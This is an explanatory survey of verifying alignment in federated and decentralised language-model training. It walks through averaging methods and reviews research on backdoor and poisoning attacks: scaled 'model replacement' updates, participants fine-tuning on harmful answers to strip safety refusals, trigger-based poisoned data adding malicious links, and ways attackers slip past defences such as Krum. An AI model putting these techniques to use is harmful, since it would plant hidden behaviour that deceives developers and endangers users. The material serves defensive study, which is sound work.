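# Does decentralised and federated training make alignment and backdoors harder to verify?

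## How training is divided among parties, and what has to be verified

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave their owners. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends back only the change in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Decentralised training is a broader term for training one model on hardware that several independent parties control, whether or not they have data to protect. Start-ups and volunteer networks now build large language models this way over ordinary internet connections.

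A developer who trains a model alone can in principle read the data, log the computation and test the result. When training is divided among many parties who may not trust one another, perhaps nobody can do all three. It then takes a combination of partial checks to judge whether the finished model is aligned (behaves as its developers and users intend) and whether a participant has planted hidden behaviour in it. How good those checks can be depends heavily on what each party sends and who receives it.

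### One round of federated averaging

Suppose three hospitals want a shared diagnostic model but may not pool their patient records. A coordinator, usually a server, holds the current weights w. One round runs like this:

1. The coordinator sends w to each hospital.
2. Hospital i trains on its own n_i examples and arrives at new weights w_i.
3. It returns its update, w_i − w, together with the number n_i.
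4. The coordinator averages the updates, counting each hospital in proportion to its number of examples, and adds that average to w.

As a formula, with n for the total number of examples:

w_next = w + Σ (n_i / n)(w_i − w)

This rule for combining updates, or aggregation, is called federated averaging. It treats each weight separately, so one weight is enough to show how it works. Suppose it starts at 1.00. Hospital A has 500 examples and moves the weight to 1.20, B has 300 and moves it to 1.10, and C has 200 and moves it to 0.50. The updates are +0.20, +0.10 and −0.50, and the hospitals' shares of the data are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average update, weighted by these shares, is 0.10 + 0.03 − 0.10 = 0.03, so the next round starts from 1.03.

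Hospital C has a fifth of the data, but its update has cancelled everything A contributed. The coordinator cannot tell why from the numbers. C's patients may differ from the others' (called heterogeneity in the literature), its software may have a bug, or someone there may want to distort the model. The coordinator also has to trust the reported n_i, because it never sees the examples. If the hospitals use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates, it does not see C's −0.50 at all.

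### Changes that make the method work for language models

Large models are hard to train this way because each exchange is as big as the model. According to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, a home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, training a model of 671 billion weights would take about 5,000 years if it were synchronised after every batch of data.

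DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), published by Arthur Douillard and colleagues in 2023, reduces how often participants communicate. Each participant takes many training steps alone, up to 500 in their experiments, before synchronising with the others. This cuts traffic by the same factor but slightly lowers the model's quality. The loss in quality grows with the number of participants. Going from one to eight is about as harmful as dividing the training computation by 1.5, and Epoch AI extrapolates, naively by its own description, that using 10,000 would be like dividing it by six.

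Decentralised training closely resembles the hospital example. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* points out that many federated settings already assume that each device holds a full copy of the model and communicates over internet-grade links, and add constraints on privacy and on how the data are distributed. Pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, mostly uses public web text, so a decentralised pre-training run can involve strangers without using any secret data.

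SparseLoCo shrinks the messages as well. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used it to train a model of 72 billion weights. Write u_i for participant i's update after 30 local steps, and e_i for whatever it left unsent in earlier rounds. The participant sends s_i, keeps a remainder for next time, and everyone moves the shared weights by the average over the R participants:

s_i = Q(Top-k(0.95 e_i + u_i))

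e_i for the next round = 0.95 e_i + u_i − s_i

w_next = w + α (s_1 + … + s_R) / R

Top-k keeps the 64 largest entries in each block of 4,096 and drops the others. Q rounds each kept entry to 2 bits, and another 12 bits record its position. A block therefore takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, about 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed for full 32-bit values. With α = 1 and no compression, the last line is federated averaging with equal shares. The team kept α at 1 for most of the run, then lowered it to 0.65 after progress had stalled. The remainders make auditing harder because a message in round 50 may carry changes that the participant computed in round 45. Anyone who wants to reproduce that message needs the stored remainder as well as the data and the starting weights.

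Some systems have no coordinator, so there is no single place where a verifier can watch every update arrive. In the simplest version, each participant averages its weights with one neighbour's, then with another's, and so on. For example, four participants might hold copies of one weight with values 1, 3, 5 and 7. If the first two average their copies and the last two do the same, the values become 2, 2, 6 and 6. If each member of the first pair then averages with a different member of the second pair, all four hold 4, the mean of the original values, although no participant saw all four of those values. Real networks are larger and messier, and their copies agree only approximately.

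Training without an averaging server can still have other central points. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish algorithmic centralisation, where one server synchronises the model, from operational centralisation, where one organisation assigns the work and monitors it. Covenant-72B had only operational centralisation. Each participant downloaded the others' compressed updates and did the averaging itself, but a validator scored the submissions and chose which ones were used.

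Participants who only want to adapt an existing model can send much less data by training an adapter, which learns a small correction to a layer and leaves its base weights W fixed. In LoRA, the usual form, the correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and the layer computes with W + BA. For a layer of 8,192 by 8,192 weights and thin matrices of width 16, the adapter has 262,144 numbers, compared with 67 million in W. Averaging adapters can lose what the participants learned. In a one-dimensional example, one participant learns B = A = 1 and another learns B = A = −1. Both have the same correction, +1, but a coordinator that averages the Bs and the As separately gets zero for each, so the combined correction is zero. Checking both adapters therefore does not verify the model produced by averaging them.

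Pipeline parallelism divides the model into stages, each a run of consecutive layers. Each participant holds and trains one stage, working on the intermediate results of the stage before it. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) built such a system, in which no party ever has the full weights.

### One owner or several

Companies that own all the machines use the same algorithms, usually because they need more power, since the largest training runs already require well over 100 megawatts and suitable sites are scarce. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In tests with the company's Gemma 4 models, the method averaged 64.1% accuracy on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5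 were also trained across several data centres, according to Kryś and colleagues.

Kryś and colleagues call this kind of multi-site training "distributed" and reserve "decentralised" for training on community-provided hardware with no central coordinating entity. They add that no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised, so a strict reading of the second definition leaves very little to study. For verification, it is more useful to distinguish cases by who controls the hardware. Google can put its own monitoring on every chip in all four regions, holds all the data, and can repeat any step it doubts. An outsider checking Google's work is in roughly the same position as if the training had taken place in a single data centre. When the participants are independent, none of them starts with the access to the others' machines that Google has to its own.

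Some projects are only partly decentralised. Pluralis, a start-up, used its Agora system to train Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, over 40 days with 330 contributor nodes. Avraham and colleagues, who work there, write that the run "was not decentralized", since it depended on the company's own nodes. Contributors could hold only the middle layers, and only Pluralis machines did the averaging. At one moment during the run, Pluralis' public dashboard, *Agora*, showed the company supplying 92% of the computing power. A verifier who trusted Pluralis would have had much less to worry about than the figure of 330 nodes suggests, but the contributors would have given little reassurance to a verifier who distrusted the company.

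### How large the real runs are

The table gives the size of five training runs. The computation column uses a common rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per parameter (weight) per token (a word or part of a word).

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations (approx.) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Invited; up to 14 nodes |
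| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Invited |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Open; up to 20 per round |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Open for middle layers; 330 nodes |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 rented GPUs |

The models have varied in quality as much as in size. Lidin and colleagues tested the first three on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. INTELLECT-1, from the company Prime Intellect, scored 32.7%. Consilience scored 24.2%, about what guessing would yield. Its maker, Nous Research, took the model as proof that training at that size over the internet was possible, and announced a turn "from provability to performance" in *The Next Phase of Psyche*. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly ahead of LLaMA-2-70B at 65.6%, which Meta had trained centrally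 in 2023 on nearly twice as many tokens.

Anyone could join Covenant-72B's training run without approval, but each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, estimates that these cost about $50 an hour and doubts that "permissionless" means much at that price. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. On average, about 24 submitted updates each round, and about 17 of them had their updates included in the model. A verifier would have few participants to deal with, but a blockchain identity does not show who is behind it or whether two identities belong to the same person.

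These decentralised training runs are far smaller than those for frontier models. Clark, in the AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449*, estimates that Covenant-72B ran on about 160 chips, whereas leading models use tens or hundreds of thousands. In December 2025, Epoch AI compared the largest decentralised models with xAI's Grok 4 and found a roughly thousandfold gap in computation. The comparison excludes Covenant-72B, which was still in training, but including it would change little because it falls within the range of the earlier runs, 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations. The gap with the leading models of late 2026 is probably larger, if frontier training has kept to the fivefold yearly increase that Epoch AI reports.

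Decentralised runs have been growing faster than that, by about 20 times a year since 2020, or 600,000-fold in total. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI does not expect this. It thinks the bandwidth problem can be solved, but that recruiting enough hardware will be difficult. Its optimistic comparison is with Bitcoin, whose network represents about $30 billion of equipment, enough to pay for a frontier-scale site. A more cautious comparison is with Folding@home, a volunteer protein-simulation project that at its peak could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, the scale of training runs in GPT-4's generation. From such cases, Epoch AI estimates that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times, and concludes that they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. The forecast matters to regulators because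 laws with compute thresholds work best when big training runs need big data centres.

Two projects have since started training models with more than 72 billion parameters, but neither completed the training. Orion-100B stopped after about two days because of cost, having used about 1/700 of Covenant-72B's computation. The company behind it, Macrocosmos, obtained the run's 48 GPUs from several providers in the United States and had not yet admitted untrusted contributors, so the run was closer to multi-site training. The 176-billion-parameter model in the *parallax draft tech report* was trained for 135 steps on four machines to test that training would start.

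Fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, needs far less hardware and is already practical across parties. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a model that the company trained both conventionally and on 24 nodes of its Psyche network. The Psyche version did better on a set of tasks. Software for this kind of work is also readily available. The survey *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) names Flower, an open-source federated learning project, as perhaps the largest effort of its kind. Developers usually instil safe behaviour during fine-tuning, so the stage most accessible to small groups of participants is also the one that affects alignment most directly.

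### What a verifier might want to establish

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or some subtler feature. For example, a coding assistant might write secure code unless a file mentions a particular client, in which case it inserts a security flaw. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If 930 out of 1,000 prompts that contain the trigger produce the flawed code, the rate is 93%. This rate is meaningful only when compared with the rate on prompts without the trigger, which is close to zero for a well-made backdoor.

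Later training can weaken a model's safety alignment, so that it starts to comply with requests for help with violence or fraud that it used to refuse, or makes things up where it used to admit uncertainty. These changes appear without a trigger, so an evaluator can look for them by giving the model the same harmful requests before and after that training and counting refusals. A backdoor is much harder to find this way because the evaluator doesn't know which trigger activates it. Covenant-72B's vocabulary has 262,208 tokens, which allows about 18 quadrillion three-token triggers, too many to test.

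A model fresh from pre-training usually has no safety alignment to lose. Strangers contributed to Covenant-72B's open pre-training run, which gave the model its knowledge, but its developers alone did the later fine-tuning that shaped its behaviour. A backdoor planted during the open run could in principle survive that fine-tuning. For Hermes 4.3, the fine-tuning itself was distributed across a network.

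People who say that they have verified a model may mean any of four claims:

1. The data were acceptable: lawful to use, of decent quality, and free of material that someone planted.
2. The participants did the agreed computation: they ran the agreed program on the agreed inputs and reported the true result.
3. No contribution was malicious.
4. The finished model behaves well, including on inputs that nobody tested.

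Some of these claims can hold while others fail. If a participant runs exactly the agreed program on text it has poisoned, the second claim holds but the first and third fail. If an honest participant scrapes a web page that a stranger has poisoned, only the first fails. If a lazy participant skips half its training steps and reports invented numbers, the second fails, though the model may be unharmed.

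The more important point for safety is that the first three together do not provide the fourth. An open contest on the Bittensor blockchain network shows why. It produced an 8.6-billion-parameter language model between June and August 2026. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the rules. Entrants took the current champion, trained it further with any method and any data, and submitted the result. An evaluator ran both versions on the same passages of text. The challenger won only if its prediction loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next token, was lower by a statistically significant margin. Over 70 days, there were 2,163 duels and the champion changed 203 times. The contest's best model averaged 62.3% on eleven benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B.

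Dendrite Holdings does not name the twelve datasets in the contest's pool or say whether anyone checked them for benchmark questions, so the first claim, that the text is lawful and clean, is already in doubt. Even if an auditor could confirm that claim, and also that repeating every duel gives the same winner and that every entrant was honest, the champion would still be a model rewarded only for predicting text. Given a request for help with a crime, it would continue in whatever way such text tends to continue, because the contest rules never required it to refuse. Dendrite Holdings documents no safety alignment for the model and warns that it may generate harmful text.

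The gap between the third claim and the fourth would exist even if a single developer did all the training, because the same data and objective would have produced much the same model. The first three claims still matter because tests of the finished model can miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody guessed, and a verifier must then rely mostly on evidence about how the model was made. A single developer can gather that evidence from its own records, but in a decentralised run it is scattered among the participants, some of whom may have a reason to falsify it.

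## How one participant's contribution changes the shared model

A participant who wants to plant something in the shared model has to get it through the averaging. Suppose ten participants hold equal amounts of data and one of the model's weights stands at 1.00. Training is nearly finished, so the updates of the nine honest participants mostly cancel out and add up to only +0.02. The tenth has trained a copy of the model with a backdoor, in which this weight is 1.30, so its update is +0.30. The coordinator adds the updates and divides by ten:

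w_next = 1.00 + (0.02 + 0.30) / 10 = 1.032

The weight has moved about a tenth of the way to where the attacker wanted it. With a thousand participants, the attacker's share of the movement would be 0.0003. Without a coordinator, the attacker's change is diluted in stages as neighbours average their weights with one another. The small change that remains also tends to fade, because the honest participants keep training on data that do not reinforce it.

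### The oversized update

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, found that this dilution did defeat an attacker who merely trained on poisoned data, unless the coordinator selected that attacker often. They also showed how little the protection was worth when nobody checked the size of the updates. An attacker who multiplies its update by ten sends +3.00 instead of +0.30:

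w_next = 1.00 + (0.02 + 3.00) / 10 = 1.302

The multiplication cancels the division, so the average is almost equal to the attacker's own model. This attack is called model replacement. The attacker is assumed to have full control of one participant, including its data, its training and the numbers it sends, but not of the coordinator or any other participant. The attack works best late in training, when the honest updates nearly cancel each other out.

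The models were tiny by present standards. The image classifier had 2.7 million weights, and the word predictor had 10 million and was trained on posts from about 83,000 Reddit users. A single attacker, selected for a single round, immediately raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. The backdoor faded over the following rounds, though even a fairly weak one in the word predictor lasted for more than 20. In a longer test, 8 hostile participants out of 80,000 were enough for 50% backdoor accuracy. Attackers who did not enlarge their updates needed 400 participants for the same effect according to the paper's introduction, or 2.5% (about 2,000) according to its results section. Backdoors lasted longest when the honest participants' data rarely contained the trigger, and *Attack of the Tails* (2020) later built attacks around such rare inputs.

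A coordinator that can see individual updates can easily spot one ten times the normal size. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes the obvious remedy of shrinking every update that exceeds a set length. With a limit of 0.30 in the example above, the +3.00 shrinks to +0.30, and the attacker again moves the weight by only 0.03. An attacker can still keep its updates under the limit and rely on taking part in many rounds. The limit is also hard to enforce under plain secure aggregation, which hides individual updates. Still, model replacement in its original form is now mostly historical, and attacks on language models have succeeded without it.

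### Hostile participants in language-model fine-tuning

In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024), hostile participants followed the training procedure exactly and changed only their data. They fine-tuned on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, while honest participants fine-tuned on ordinary conversations. Such pairs are not hard to find, since safety researchers publish examples of bad answers for others to train against. The attackers needed no access to the coordinator, the aggregation rule or the other participants.

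Ten participants, three of them hostile, held 500 examples each and trained an adapter for Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta. In each of 100 rounds, the coordinator drew three participants at random and averaged their versions of the adapter. The main results use two of the study's four benign datasets, LMSYS-Chat and WildChat, which consist of real conversations with chatbots. The researchers combined each with two harmful datasets, the public BeaverTails and MaliciousGen, which they generated with another language model. They then gave each finished model harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. MD-Judge, a language model trained for the task, classified the replies as safe or unsafe, and the table shows the percentage it classified as safe.

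| Honest data and harmful data | No attack | Attack | Best of six existing defences | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails | 66.2 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 84.2 |
| WildChat and BeaverTails | 43.3 | 12.3 | 14.0 | 82.1 |
| LMSYS-Chat and MaliciousGen | 66.2 | 11.4 | 16.7 | 83.1 |
| WildChat and MaliciousGen | 43.3 | 5.8 | 10.2 | 72.5 |

According to the paper's summary, the attack lowers safety by up to 70%, existing defences recover at most 4 percentage points, and a repair step recovers up to 69. The 70% must be a relative figure, because no row in the results loses 70 points, while the second row loses 31, or 72% of its starting score. The other two figures are slightly lower than those in the full results, where one defence gains 5.4 points and the repair step gains 71.7. One defence gained 15 points on a cruder measure that only searches the replies for set phrases.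 But by MD-Judge's count, every model that relied on an existing defence gave safe replies less than 28% of the time.

All six defences are forms of robust aggregation, which compares participants' updates with one another and discounts those that look out of place. Ye and colleagues think the defences fail because learning to answer harmful requests is so similar to learning to answer ordinary ones. Training on a detailed answer about making a weapon pushes the model in much the same direction as training on one about baking bread, towards answering directly and at length. The difference in topic may barely show in an update made up of several million numbers.

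To check this, the researchers took a more varied group of six honest and four hostile participants and measured the cosine similarity of their updates, or how closely two updates point in the same direction. The hostile participants' updates did not cluster together. Krum, a defence that keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, gave two honest participants a weight of zero.

The experiment's design probably also made defence harder. If the coordinator draws three participants from a pool of ten that includes three attackers, 22 of the 120 possible draws contain two or three attackers. So attackers outnumber honest participants in about 18% of rounds, and a rule that favours the majority's updates will favour theirs. Adding participants does not help if the number of attackers grows in proportion. With 50 and 100 participants, 30% of them hostile, the attacked models scored 11.4% and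 9.4%.

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, repeated the experiment with two newer models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and varied the share of hostile participants. On the Llama model, two hostile participants out of ten lowered the MD-Judge score from 75.8% to 20.8%, and five lowered it to 7.7%. When 30% of participants were hostile, seven defences based on comparing updates helped little, and the best reached 20.6% on the first pair of datasets.

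However, they also found a way to identify the hostile updates. Before the federated training began, they trained a simple classifier on adapter updates that they had produced themselves and labelled as benign or malicious. When the coordinator used this classifier to give suspicious participants less weight, the best version of the method restored the score to 77.1%. The explanation given by Ye and colleagues therefore needs qualifying, because although hostile updates do not stand out from the group, they do resemble other hostile updates, and a coordinator that already has examples can use that resemblance to detect them.

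The classifier learned from other samples of the same datasets that the attackers used, which made their attacks easier to recognise than unfamiliar ones would be. It also requires all participants to start their adapters from the same random seed, and a classifier trained for one base model may work badly on another. Its precision falls as training goes on and the updates drift, unless each participant maintains a second adapter just for inspection, which a dishonest participant could falsify.

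### Repair by the coordinator

The last column of the table shows a defence that Ye and colleagues applied after the attack. After the final round, the coordinator fine-tuned the shared adapter for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, which paired harmful requests with safe answers and ordinary requests with helpful ones. The table's figures are for examples written by a separate language model. When the attacked model wrote its own examples, scores were 57.7% to 72.9%. Examples from an existing dataset worked much less well, with scores of 13.3% to 44.2%. Fine-tuning on the separate model's examples changed helpfulness by less than 0.3 points on a ten-point scale.

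The repaired models were safer than unattacked models that had not been repaired, because the honest participants had trained on ordinary chat, which taught the model only a limited amount about refusing. When the researchers applied the same repair to an unattacked WildChat model, it reached 74.6%, in the same range as the 82.1% and 72.5% of the two attacked models. The repair therefore seems to work as ordinary safety training whose result depends fairly little on the model's earlier training.

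That would help a verifier. If the model's refusals come mainly from the last 500 steps, and one party ran those steps on 1,000 examples that it can show to an inspector, then checking the refusals is about as hard as it would be for a model trained by a single developer. A network without a coordinator would have to appoint someone to run those steps, and everyone else would have to trust that party to make the final changes to the model.

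It is unclear how far these results generalise. The attackers in these experiments made the model comply with harmful requests in general, and the tests used plain harmful requests. The attackers planted no backdoor, and the repair data would contain a backdoor's trigger only by chance. The researchers also acknowledge that they tried only one base model.

### Poisoned data among honest participants

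In the attacks described so far, the attacker was a participant. Zhao, Hu and Liu's *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) assumed that every participant and the coordinator were honest. The attacker could only put poisoned examples into public or crowdsourced data, which participants then collected without knowing it was poisoned. The trigger was either a common word or a few rare strings, and it was meant to make the model add a malicious link to the end of an otherwise normal answer.

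Ten participants fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B on question-answering data. When 10% of each participant's examples were poisoned, the attack success rate was between 93% and 99.5%, depending on the model, dataset and trigger. With 6% poisoned it was close to 95%, and with 2% it was above 70%. The researchers summarise their results more cautiously, as success above 85% with less than 10% of the data poisoned. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed.

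When all participants push a weight in the same direction, no single update stands out. In the arithmetic from the start of this section, one participant who sends +0.30 moves the average of ten by 0.03. Ten participants who each send an extra +0.03 move it by the same amount, because averaging dilutes a change that only one participant makes but preserves a change they all make. If the honest updates for that weight normally range from −0.20 to +0.20, an extra 0.03 is too small to notice in any one of them. A rule that flags outliers would miss it too, because the same push is present in all ten.

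To follow this during training, Zhao and colleagues split the average update into a part along the "backdoor direction" and a remainder, and took the ratio of their squared lengths:

BSNR = (length along the backdoor direction)² / (length of the remainder)²

With lengths of 0.03 and 0.10, the ratio is 0.0009 / 0.01 = 0.09. In the researchers' runs, the ratio rose quickly, peaked and then declined. Once the model has learned to produce the link, the poisoned examples cause almost no error and so hardly change the weights, which means the decline is not a sign that the backdoor was going away. A coordinator that began inspecting updates late in training would therefore find even less than one that had watched from the start. The coordinator also could not compute this ratio itself, because the researchers found the backdoor direction by comparing affected participants with clean ones, and a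 coordinator does not know which are which.

Poisoned data was also more effective when spread across more participants. With 10% of each affected participant's data poisoned, the attack success rate was under 1% when one participant was affected and above 60% when four were, which amounts to 4% of all the data. Poisoning 2% of all the data, spread evenly over all ten participants, worked at least as well.

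In Zhao and colleagues' results, Krum and another defence, FreqFed, kept the attack success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data, but failed once affected participants were the majority. The paper calls existing defences fundamentally ineffective against this threat, but its results show only that these defences fail when their assumption of an unaffected majority is false. That is still serious, since participants who draw on the same public sources could easily all be affected.

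A single developer who collected the same data would also collect the poisoned examples, but could search the whole dataset at once. In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters with GraCeFul, a method that screens training examples by the changes they would cause in the model. When ten participants each ran it on their own tenth of a dataset, it found only 47% to 79% of the poisoned examples, because each participant had too few examples for the poisoned ones to form a clear group. In one of the four tests, the attack still succeeded 92% of the time.

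The proposed remedy is for participants to screen their examples together without sharing data. Each participant groups its examples by the changes they would cause in the model and sends the coordinator only the centre of its largest group. The coordinator combines these centres into one reference point and sends it back, and each participant discards the examples that do not group with it. With 25 participants, each with 10% poisoned data, this caught 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. Krum left the rate above 90% in 12 of them. So splitting up the data weakens a defence, but cooperation can restore much of its strength. However, the method depends on participants who want to find the poison. A hostile one could report a false centre or keep its bad examples, and an outsider would have only the participants'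 word that the screening took place.

### How large a share attackers could really have

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that no real system would face as many hostile participants as the 20% or 30% used in some experiments. Earlier research on attacks that damage a model's general accuracy had assumed that 20% to 50% of participants were hostile. Google's Gboard keyboard, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations, so an attacker with a 25% share would control 250 million phones. Buying them would cost over $6 billion at the paper's price of about $25 for a cheap handset. An insider who could control that many phones could probably take over the coordinator instead.

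The paper's realistic maximum is 0.1% of participants for an attacker who can only poison data and 0.01% for one who fully controls the devices. Attacks within these limits did little damage. On a standard image-recognition task, even with plain averaging, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with poisoned data and to 82.9% with manipulated updates. Limiting the size of updates removed most of this damage.

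However, these experiments measured damage to accuracy across all inputs and did not test backdoors. To lower general accuracy, an attacker has to outweigh the honest participants on the inputs they are all training on. A backdoor concerns inputs that the honest participants may never see, so there is little to outweigh. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that simple data poisoning can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 8 hostile participants out of 80,000, or 0.01%, which is the share treated as realistic in *Back to the Drawing Board*, although their attack relied on oversized updates.

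Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, did include backdoors. They simulated 100 participants, of whom 1% to 10% were hostile, and the coordinator picked ten at random for each round. Random selection weakens an attacker considerably. To have at least four hostile participants in 99% of rounds, the attacker would need to control 71 of the 100. With ten hostile participants, four or more are selected in fewer than 1% of rounds, and none are selected in a third of rounds. Under these conditions the attacks became unstable and depended heavily on the dataset. Several that had looked reliable in idealised tests either stopped working or visibly harmed the model's normal performance.

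The same researchers recommend reporting the attack success rate averaged over the last tenth of training, not just the final round. If the rate swings between 5% and 95% between rounds, the final round alone could make the attack look like a complete failure or a complete success. An evaluator who tests only the released version has the same problem. All 14 federated learning platforms in their survey offer plain averaging, but only three list a robust alternative, so in practice dilution and random selection are often the only protection.

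Their text models were classifiers, which sort film reviews or news stories into categories. There is little evidence on chat models at low attacker shares. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Tao and colleagues tested a share below 20%. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), which attacks the safety training of Llama2-7B in a federated setting, treats the share an attacker needs as an important measure of the threat, because a small share is easier to obtain and harder to detect. *FedGraph* (October 2026) still described backdoors in federated fine-tuning as underexplored.

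The argument from Gboard also probably does not carry over to decentralised training of large models, where participants are few. Covenant-72B used about 17 updates per round, so a single participant supplied around 6% of the average and four would have supplied nearly a quarter. At Cruz's estimate of $50 an hour each, four places would cost about $200 an hour, so the cost of hardware would not have kept a determined attacker out, as it would with 250 million phones. The attacker would still have had to get past the validator that scored the submissions, and nobody has shown that the fine-tuning results hold for pre-training a model ten times as large.

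In a group of three hospitals or banks, one hostile member is a third of the total, and Shejwalkar and colleagues rely on contracts and professional security to guard against this. An institution that sabotaged a joint model would risk a lawsuit or prosecution for very little gain. That seems right for deliberate sabotage. Shejwalkar and colleagues also spread poisoned records evenly over 50 institutions and saw no effect on accuracy, whereas Zhao, Hu and Liu spread poisoned examples evenly over ten participants and got a working backdoor. The two results are compatible, since the attack on accuracy had to outweigh the honest data, while the backdoor only had to add something to it. Contracts also don't bind the strangers who wrote the text that the institutions train on. If all the institutions download the same contaminated dataset, every participant is affected even though none is hostile.

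## Robust averaging and its proven limits

A plain average lets any single participant decide the result. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* for any rule that adds up the updates with fixed weights. The attacker subtracts the weighted sum of the others' updates from the result it wants, then scales up the difference to offset its own small weight. Model replacement is a simpler version of this attack for the late stage of training, when the other updates nearly cancel out. Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, through malice or a fault. Robust aggregation rules are designed to limit the influence of such participants on the result.

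### Clipping, median, trimmed mean and Krum

Norm clipping shortens any update that is longer than a set limit M. The length of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

clipped update = update × min(1, M / length)

An update of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5. If the maximum length M is 0.25, the update is scaled down to (0.15, 0.20), which is half as long but points the same way. The coordinator can also add a small random number to each weight of the average to try to weaken whatever remains of a backdoor.

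*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* found that clipping considerably limited the backdoors known in 2019. Clipping was less effective in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), where three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still succeeded 60% to 70% of the time, and noise lowered two of those rates only to 57% and 55%. Stricter clipping and more noise do stop backdoors, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that settings strict enough to defeat theirs also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

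The median and the trimmed mean treat each weight separately. For each one, the coordinator sorts the values participants sent. The median is the middle value. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the values from each end and averages the rest, so the coordinator has to guess how many participants are Byzantine.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates. If at most f of the n participants are Byzantine, the coordinator scores each update by adding up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it. It then adopts only the update with the lowest score. The proof that this works requires 2f + 2 < n. The score must count only near neighbours. If it included every distance, one attacker could send a far-off update that moved the centre of the group away from the honest updates, and an accomplice could submit an update at that centre and have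 it selected. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

A small example shows how the rules differ. Four honest participants send +0.02, +0.10, +0.13 and +0.19 for one weight, which average 0.11. A fifth, hostile participant sends either +3.00 or +0.19.

| Rule | Result if the attacker sends +3.00 | Result if the attacker sends +0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.688 | 0.126 |
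| Mean after clipping at 0.30 | 0.148 | 0.126 |
| Median | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Trimmed mean (one value dropped from each end) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Krum (f = 1) | 0.13 | 0.19 |

All the robust rules cope with the wild value, but with the modest one, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum end up further from 0.11 than the plain mean does. Krum does worst because the attacker has copied an honest participant's value. Each of the two matching updates has one neighbour at distance zero and another at 0.06, which gives a score of 0.0036. This is lower than the 0.0045 of the update at +0.13, so Krum selects the copied value. An attacker can still shift the result in its favour while staying within the range of honest values.

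Considering only one weight also understates the difficulty, because a slight bias in each of millions of weights can add up to a large error in the model. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the worst-case error of the median and trimmed mean grows with the square root of the number of weights, which is a factor of 2,000 for an adapter with four million weights. More elaborate estimators avoid this growth. The median, trimmed mean and Krum also need the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

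### The breakdown point when honest data differ

The early proofs assumed that all honest participants draw their data from the same source. Their updates then differ only by chance, and the differences shrink as each participant gets more data. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that the trimmed mean's error on well-behaved problems is, apart from constants, about

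a/√m + 1/√(mn)

where a is the Byzantine share, m the number of examples per participant and n the number of participants. With 100 participants, 10,000 examples each and a Byzantine share of 10%, the two terms are 0.001 each. A hundred times more data would make both ten times smaller, and no algorithm can improve on this rate.

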